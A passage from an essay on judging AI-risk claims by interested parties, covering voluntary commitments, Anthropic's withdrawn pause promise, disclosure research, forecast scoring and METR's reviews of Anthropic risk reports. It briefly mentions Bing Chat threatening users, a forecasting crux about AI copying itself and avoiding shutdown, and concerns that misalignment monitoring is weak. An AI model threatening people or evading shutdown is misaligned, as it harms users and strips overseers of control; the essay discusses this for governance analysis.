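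That last inference is weaker than it looks. Amodei could reply that Anthropic needs money to keep competing, and that a careful company can do no good if it falls far behind. Karpf could answer that this would excuse any profitable decision. Neither reply would settle the question, because the same conduct fits both a worried man who wants influence and an ambitious man who is also worried, and Amodei himself may not know which he is.

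Karpf's main argument gets around the problem. He says that it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation *even if* its leaders have good intentions. Every proposal in Amodei's essay, he argues, benefits Anthropic, and Anthropic can revise its support when a proposal gets in the way. Amodei compares his outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. (Whether evaluators could be independent of a company that gives them desks is a separate difficulty.)

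Karpf says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, but also that he wants the government to impose Anthropic's practices on everyone. The first description is slightly unfair to Amodei, who called on governments to make the other companies accept evaluators and later asked for government power to block training. Under the second, which is more accurate, the government would enforce rules that a company had written.

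A chief executive's sincerity doesn't make it safe to let him draft a safety law, as the skewed valuations by the mock buyers' and sellers' agents suggest. He will probably think that the practices his company already follows are the important ones, and he may be right about some of them. The law will also remain in force if he changes his mind, retires, or loses an argument with his shareholders.

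The useful questions about a proposed law concern power: who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, who can overrule a company, on what evidence and how quickly, and what happens if the company is wrong. A legislator can answer these from the text of the bill without forming any opinion about Amodei's character. She can take his warning seriously as evidence without trusting him to write the law.

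The principle needs limits. It would be silly to reject compulsory audits just because Anthropic would benefit from them, since a rule can help a company and the public at once. Legislators also can't shut the companies out, because the companies know things about their models that nobody else does. The companies can give evidence without writing the rules, just as a drug company submits its trial results but doesn't sit on the panel that approves the drug. The same caution should apply to everyone else who offers to write the rules, including investors who want no approval system and safety groups whose members might staff a new agency.

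Sincerity still matters wherever a company is free to do as it likes. No law made Anthropic promise to admit evaluators in September, so for now the public depends on the company wanting to keep its word. People would have less need to know what its chief executive privately believes if the law controlled more of the company's conduct.

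## Reassurances and promises from people with a stake

AI companies often answer fears about their products by promising to be careful. A promise is easier to check than a forecast of catastrophe, because the company usually has to keep it or break it eventually. A researcher's or investor's claim that the danger is exaggerated is harder to check than a promise, but listeners can ask the same questions about the person making it as about people who warn of the danger.

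### What sixteen companies promised the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and report publicly on their limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments, and nobody had the job of checking whether they kept them.

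In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the companies' eight commitments using 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company gives access to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only to staff who need it. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

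The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. All sixteen companies had described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them, but the researchers found published safety evaluations from only five.

Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, apparently because they gave Palantir zero in the first and full marks in the second. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero. The next-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where eight companies scored zero.

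The overall scores are probably a little generous. Half of the companies automatically got four of the 30 points for promises about labeling AI-made images and sound, because their models produced neither.

### Not doing something and not disclosing it

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which isn't the same as a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights very well but not disclose how, to avoid helping thieves.

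How much we can infer from a company's silence depends on how much reason it had to speak. Suppose that 70 out of 100 companies guard their weights well, and that 40% of those publish evidence of it. Then 72 companies publish nothing, and 42 of them, or 58%, are guarding their weights well. But a company that pays outsiders to find flaws needs them to know about it. If 70 out of 100 companies have such a program and 90% of those publicize it, only 7 of the 37 silent companies, or 19%, have one. So the eight zeros for rewarding outsiders are more worrying than the zeros for guarding weights. (The percentages here are invented.)

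A good score can mislead as well, because it rests on the company's own account. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was doing something else that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

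Some companies said they had kept their promises, but Wang and colleagues disagreed. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models. The researchers gave points only for sharing information that wasn't already public, though Meta earned three of the four points for information sharing on other grounds. Salesforce cited its program that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but didn't say the program covered its AI systems.

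Meta's reading of its promise isn't absurd, since governments can read what Meta publishes. But public reporting was a separate commitment, so on that reading the promise to share information would add almost nothing. Salesforce could settle the matter with one sentence. Neither case is good evidence of lying, because the commitments were vague, and a company judging whether it kept a vague promise will tend to decide that it did.

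### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out levels of danger for AI models and required stricter safety measures at each higher level, loosely following the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If its models outgrew its safety measures, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until the measures caught up. It expected its most important near-term commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints".

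In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy. The May 2025 version of the policy still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable.

Anthropic removed the commitment on February 24, 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safety measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the stricter measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

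The old promise had exceptions too, and they had grown over time:

| Version | When Anthropic said it would hold back | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its models outgrew its safety measures | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Whenever it lacked adequate safeguards | It might lower its standards if a rival reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards |
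| February 2026 | If it had a clear lead in building a highly capable model, or if all competitors with such models had strong safeguards | No promise to delay in other situations |
| July 2026 | In the same two situations | Elsewhere, it "would strongly consider pausing" |

The July 2026 version was still in force at the start of December.

### The reasons for dropping it

Anthropic attributed the change to competition in its February 2026 policy. It said that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

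In an announcement alongside the policy, Anthropic (2026) added that it sometimes couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of the danger levels. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests weren't enough to show that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were out before the studies ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and it thought a single company might be unable to implement the strictest security measures.

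These difficulties are real, but competition was hardly a surprise. Anthropic had rivals in 2023 and had allowed for a reckless one in the first version. The argument is also too broad, because a company can nearly always name a rival it considers less careful.

One way to test the argument is to see whether the company is pushing hard for laws that bind every developer. It should be, if it would gladly pause when its rivals had to pause as well. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's efforts fell short of what its own logic required, as they wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The evidence since then is mixed. The bill Anthropic was circulating in October was weak, but in November its chief executive called for government power to block dangerous training.

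Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later warmed to it. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger was serious, whereas a published report admitting high risk wouldn't draw as much attention. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

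But they had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause, and they pointed out that exceptions in the old policy had made all its commitments conditional. The new policy changed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict measures and could relax them if rivals didn't match them. It now begins with looser measures and tightens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on the risks of its models.

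Williams and Freund saw three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it formally but use the exception when needed, or drop it openly and explain why. They preferred the third. That seems right, but Anthropic could also have replaced the promise with more demanding ones that didn't depend on rivals. Williams and Freund suggest some, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain level.

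### What people thought Anthropic had promised

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that it was better to withdraw the promise openly than to break it quietly later, and he thanked Anthropic for doing so. But he thought Anthropic had still broken a promise that people had relied on, and that it should lose trust as a result. From then on, he wrote, "there are no commitments, only statements of intent." In his view, even a good reason for breaking a promise doesn't undo the harm of having made it.

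Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on what it had led people to believe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear". In the LessWrong discussion of the change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the text stated the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never revise them. Habryka answered that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

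Hubinger's defense is fair as a reading of his own sentence. But someone deciding whether to trust a company, or to work for it, wants to know whether it will stop, and they can't learn that from a clear condition that the company can delete. Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and had pushed for the change, accepted part of this criticism. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he noted that the company had always been free to revise the policy, but said it had been easy to get the impression that it was a binding promise, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that."

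### Why a sincere promise can be a poor guide

Anthropic quite possibly meant its promise in 2023. It developed filters to block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, partly to comply with the policy, and brought in the next level of safeguards in May 2025. An entirely cynical company could have skipped this work. But that same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Its explanation, that the dangers at that level didn't call for such protection, may be true, but a company that found the standard too hard to meet could have given the same one.

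Sincerity matters less here than one might expect. Suppose 90 out of 100 companies that make such a promise mean it, but only 30 of those 90 would keep it once that meant falling behind their rivals, and none of the ten insincere companies would. A listener who knows only that a company has made the promise should think there is a 30% chance that the company will keep it. If she knew for certain that the company was sincere, she should raise this to 33%. She would learn far more by finding out what the company would have to give up to keep the promise and who can enforce it.

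In 2023 nobody knew how much Anthropic would lose by keeping its promise. By 2026 it had much more business to lose and thought a pause would probably put more careless companies in the lead. Like DuPont with its promise about CFCs, Anthropic decided for itself when the conditions of its promise had been met, but it could also rewrite those conditions.

Smaller promises can be more informative. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal system that found at least as many ways around its weapons safeguards as the outsiders it rewards for finding them. It said it was moderately confident of success. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reported reaching the goal on October 6. The company graded its own work, but by giving a date, a measure and a level of confidence, it at least made a claim definite enough to be wrong.

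### A pause without a promise

Nine months after Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

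The delay is some evidence that Anthropic still cares about what it promised in 2023, but it's hard to say how much, because outsiders can't check when the training would otherwise have begun. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have been alarmed. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since Amodei announced several other things in the same essay.

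He also said that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. This is probably a better signal than the delay, because it commits highly paid employees and because hundreds of colleagues would know if the claim were false.

Mowshowitz had pledged in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. A six-week pause may be too short to count, but more people should make pledges like this, because a critic who says in advance what would change his mind can't so easily explain away good behavior later.

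Outsiders cannot check what is now Anthropic's most sweeping promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The 2023 promise depended on tests and safety measures, which outsiders could at least argue about, whereas this one depends on what the company believes. It could be sincere and still never take effect, because people are slow to reach conclusions that would oblige them to give up a great deal.

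### Researchers and investors who say there is less to fear

Other people reassure the public without promising anything. Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company, is one of them. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI, argued in 2024 that governments should keep to their existing rules until they understood "the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems", meaning the risks AI adds to those that computers already pose.

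Critics of AI companies ask whether executives gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. LeCun had dismissed fears of an AI takeover for years before he founded his company, so he didn't invent his opinion to promote it. But for much of that time he worked for Meta, which also had a stake. This doesn't count against his sincerity, because a scientist who thinks AI is safe has good reason to take a job building it, and he may have chosen his employer to suit his opinions.

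We can also ask whether people without the same stake agree. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe aren't meaningful because there are no past cases to calibrate them. Some of the AI researchers in the survey that Scott Alexander cites also put the chance of disaster below 10%. The calmer view, like the fear, evidently isn't something that investors or companies made up.

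Casado's position also suits an investor in AI, so his word alone should hardly reassure anyone, any more than the imaginary lobbyist's.

But Casado offers an argument that anyone can assess. Comparing AI with what is already available makes sense. If the only dangerous information a chatbot gives out is information anyone can find with a search engine, restricting the chatbot won't achieve much.

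Casper and colleagues have a good reply, which is that waiting doesn't by itself produce the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on them, so other researchers couldn't learn much from the episode. If governments won't require companies to disclose such problems until there is good evidence of danger, the evidence may stay inside the companies. Casper and colleagues therefore want rules that produce information, such as requirements to document and report risks, to come before rules that restrict what companies build. Someone who agrees with Casado about restrictions could accept this, but his principle as he states it would delay both kinds of rule.

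### Five undisclosed ties

The charge of distortion is more specific against *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers. They argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen had ties to AI companies that the article didn't disclose. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta. Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded companies, including World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl.

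In October 2024 the writers added a note to the article saying that several of them had "unlisted affiliations" and that the piece expressed only their personal views. Oddly for a disclosure, the note didn't name the people or the companies.

There is strong evidence that the authors failed to disclose relevant interests. A determined reader could have looked up those interests, but an official who thought the article was advice from seventeen independent academics would have been misled. Listing the companies would have taken a few lines.

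The evidence that these interests changed the article's conclusions is much weaker. Casper and colleagues list no such ties for the other twelve authors, and all seventeen called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, which companies don't always welcome. Bommasani later helped write the White House commitments study, which gave Meta, Pineau's employer, a zero for protecting its model weights. This doesn't rule out some influence, but to find it, someone would have to compare drafts or check whether the authors with company ties had argued for a higher standard of evidence than the others.

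Casper and colleagues offer no evidence that any of the five disbelieved what they signed. They invite readers to guess which of several quotations come from the AI debate and which from old arguments about tobacco and climate change. The quotations sound alike, as Casper and colleagues intended. But honest scientists also ask for more evidence when they don't have enough, so the resemblance doesn't show much about anyone's motives. Casper and colleagues also have a mild interest of their own, as academics who would benefit if companies had to share more information with researchers.

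Karnofsky handled the matter better. He began *We're Not Ready*, an essay in favor of policies like Anthropic's, by saying that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. This let readers discount his argument as they saw fit, though they don't always do so. In 2026, when Karnofsky defended the removal of Anthropic's promise to pause, one commenter was astonished that people had written "walls of text" in response without mentioning how much money he and Amodei stood to make.

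## Methods that do not depend on judging sincerity

Readers who learned of Karnofsky's stake still didn't know whether his argument was right, and proof of his sincerity wouldn't have settled the question either. People can sometimes investigate AI risk without judging motives. They can have opponents work on a question together, score everyone's forecasts, require people to disclose their interests, or send someone to inspect what a company has.

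### Opponents working together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree decide together what evidence would matter and then look for it. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, tried this with AI risk in April and May 2023. In a tournament the year before, specialists had estimated a much higher risk than superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records of predicting world events. For the collaboration, the institute recruited 22 people. Half were worried specialists, and half were skeptics, mostly superforecasters.

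The participants spent eight weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. They also looked for cruxes, which here meant questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might change someone's estimate of the danger from AI by 2100.

At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparable disaster by 2100 was 25%, and the skeptics' was 0.1%. At the end, the estimates were 20% and 0.12%, so the worried group's figure had gone from 250 times the skeptics' to about 170 times. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

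One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

It is easy to see why cruxes are so hard to find. Suppose a worried specialist thinks a "yes" is 60% likely, and would move from 20% to 24% after a "yes" and to 14% after a "no". A skeptic thinks a "yes" is 10% likely, and would move from 0.12% to 1% or to 0.02%. If the answer is "no", the gap between them shrinks from about 20 points to 14. If it is "yes", the skeptic becomes eight times as worried, but the gap *grows* to 23 points because the specialist is more worried too. (These numbers are invented.)

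The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some skeptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of severe harm in that period, including extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, was 30%, compared with 40% for the worried group. So much of the disagreement was about timing and which outcomes to count.

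The project had only 22 participants, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the discussions caused even the small changes. The journal article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), describes it as exploring the limits of the method. The institute has since set up a standing panel through which it regularly asks experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. It would be interesting to ask the same 22 people the old questions again, because AI has changed so much since 2023.

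### Mapping arguments without the arguers

An observer can also look for the source of a disagreement without anyone's cooperation. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Two models separately broke each argument into its premises, and a third compared their results and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values.

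Koçak and colleagues then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. In 82% of the pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. Of the underlying disagreements, 40% were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values, although current facts made up 39% of the premises. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how gradually AI will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

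The study makes no claims about why people argue as they do. It assumes that speakers are trying to be coherent, but not that they are honest, so it would treat a liar's argument the same as a sincere one. If an executive's real reason for optimism is that he owns shares, the study's map of the arguments won't show it.

The models also had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of conclusions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no reservations about 196, but a plausible missing premise isn't necessarily the speaker's own. As with steelmanning, that matters mainly to someone who wants to know what LeCun himself thinks. The map shows that it would be worth finding out whether AI failures are recoverable, but it doesn't answer that question.

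### Scoring forecasts

Anyone can score a forecast that gives a probability and a date, whatever the forecaster's motives. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gave AI a 7% chance of solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics by the end of 2027. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, which would make his score (1 - 0.07)², or about 0.86. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A fair comparison of forecasters needs many questions, because the result of a single one is weak evidence of accuracy.

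Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies, who had the most obvious reason to exaggerate, were only slightly too optimistic. A listener who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

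Some of the forecasts were far too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

Forecasters did better on some shorter-term questions. The research group Epoch AI compared predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%, but the median forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low.

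Todd's result is good evidence against dismissing the leaders' forecasts as sales talk, but weaker evidence that the leaders are good forecasters. Someone who predicts a hot summer every year to sell ice cream will be right whenever a summer is hot, so we would need to see the leaders' forecasts in a period when AI stalled. The leaders also see unreleased models and partly control the outcome. They seldom give probabilities, so somebody has to decide what they predicted, and a window of six to 18 months is generous.

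Someone who predicts AI progress accurately won't necessarily be right about AI risk. LeCun could be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right that its failures are recoverable, or the other way round. Three years after its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-range questions and found that the more accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than the others.

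It is still reasonable to trust the superforecasters' low risk estimates somewhat less than before, to the extent that those estimates assumed slow progress. The estimate of a superforecaster who thought AI would be easy to control at any speed is as credible as it was before.

Scoring the risk forecasts directly would take a very long time. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years and another gives 0.1%. If the ten years pass without catastrophe, the first person had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second had given it 99.9%. The second probability is 1.11 times the first, so a listener who had trusted the two people equally should now favor the second by only 53% to 47%.

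### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosing interests seems the easiest remedy. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of coins in jars they had seen only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the participant's guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was high, and only some of the people they advised knew this.

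Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict of interest about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Their guesses were less accurate than those of people who didn't know about it, and they earned less, while their advisers earned more.

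The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice, as speakers do in models of cheap talk. They may also have felt that exaggerating was acceptable once people had been warned. An AI executive who opens with "Of course, I own shares" might likewise feel freer to exaggerate.

Later experiments suggest that the effect of disclosure depends on who discloses and when. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted conflicted advice less after the adviser disclosed the conflict, but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers reject the conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose it were more likely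 to reject it, and gave better advice as a result.

Experts don't necessarily make much use of disclosures. Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at an American medical journal that randomly determined whether reviewers saw the authors' disclosures. Seeing them made no detectable difference to the scores reviewers gave the papers.

None of this excuses the five academics who left their company ties out of an article on AI policy. Readers can't discount an interest they don't know about, and others need the information to study whether interests affect conclusions. But disclosure probably does the most good before anyone takes the money. A scientist may decline a consulting fee if she will have to list it, but an executive with $50 million in shares will disclose them and keep them.

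### Letting outsiders in

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, avoids one conflict of interest by refusing cash from AI companies for its work. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's own models, and has repeatedly accepted a report's conclusion while criticizing the argument for it.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used a model. METR thought the survey was too small and poorly framed to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR could correct this error without a theory of how it had happened. It would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, and agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests.

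Anthropic's August report also covered the danger that its models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their makers don't want, and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this as low. METR gave its verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Their verdict is much less reassuring than a rating of "low", since the models keep getting more capable.

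Mowshowitz had read the public version and was moderately reassured, assuming Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst of it. Jurkovic and colleagues saw the internal version, and examples missing from the public one made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

However, the reviewers worked only from the company's report, called their review "relatively lightweight", and had agreed that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything. Akinai (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access* (in Japanese) that in mid-October the company began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, along with desks and computers, and gave up its veto over their risk analysis.

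The six saw far more than the public did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason. At least METR had the right to tell readers that the redactions existed and how much they mattered.

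### Are the outsiders independent?

Karpf, who doubts that sincere executives should shape their own regulation, pointed out that bank supervisors have legal authority. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, goes further and answers no. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. It takes no cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which would cost a paying customer millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, by way of the RAND Corporation, to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

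Most of this description is fair. Gyges concedes there is no proof that anyone intended the RAND money for METR. Gyges also calls Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors a malicious lie, but the facts don't establish that and the argument doesn't depend on it. An evaluator with friends at the company is a problem even if everyone involved is sincere, as the experiment with the auditors suggested.

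But the ties don't weaken all of METR's findings equally. If its staff don't want to upset their friends or lose access, they have a reason to go easy on Anthropic, so their agreement that the risk is low deserves less weight and their complaints about the report deserve more. METR also has a reason to find danger, because an organization that measures dangerous abilities in AI would have less to do if there weren't any. A second evaluator with different friends and funders, checking the same material, would help with both problems.

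The lack of legal force is harder to overcome. METR can publish its opinion that a safeguard is inadequate, but it can't stop a release or fine anybody, and it might hesitate to publish something that would lose it access to the company. A law could give evaluators a right to continued access and a regulator the power to act on what they find. It wouldn't make them competent, though, and a government inspector who had never trained a model might miss what METR's staff would see.

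Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape control. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that hidden and severe misalignment is "very unlikely", and supports this partly with evidence that makes it "somewhat unlikely". An auditor can judge whether the reasoning is careful, but has no known right answer to compare the conclusion with.

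### One claim, four methods

The same report contained a more definite claim. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This matters for safety because the faster AI improves itself, the less time people have to find and fix problems.

In an adversarial collaboration, Anthropic and a critic could agree in advance to pick 200 research tasks, let staff use AI on a random half, and compare how long the two halves took. If the tasks without AI took 1.8 times as long, both would have to accept that figure for those tasks. They might still disagree about whether it held for the company's research as a whole, which also depends on computing power and good ideas. They might also disagree about whether a speedup of that size was dangerous.

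The claim can't be scored as a forecast yet because it is about the present. Anthropic could turn it into one, for example by giving a 70% chance that the speedup will exceed 3 by August 2027. A series of such forecasts would show how well the company understands its own progress, if someone outside the company could measure the results. The forecasts wouldn't show how likely a catastrophe is at any given speedup.

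Disclosing that Anthropic has a stake would hardly help. A low figure makes the company look safe and a high one makes it look powerful, so readers wouldn't know which way to adjust the figure.

Outsiders learned the most when they had access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found less certainty in the private version of the report than in the public one. The private version's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but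 thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR couldn't publish most of its evidence or make Anthropic act on it. It also didn't establish whether anyone had meant to mislead. The statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" may have been true, but it still left readers more confident than the company was.
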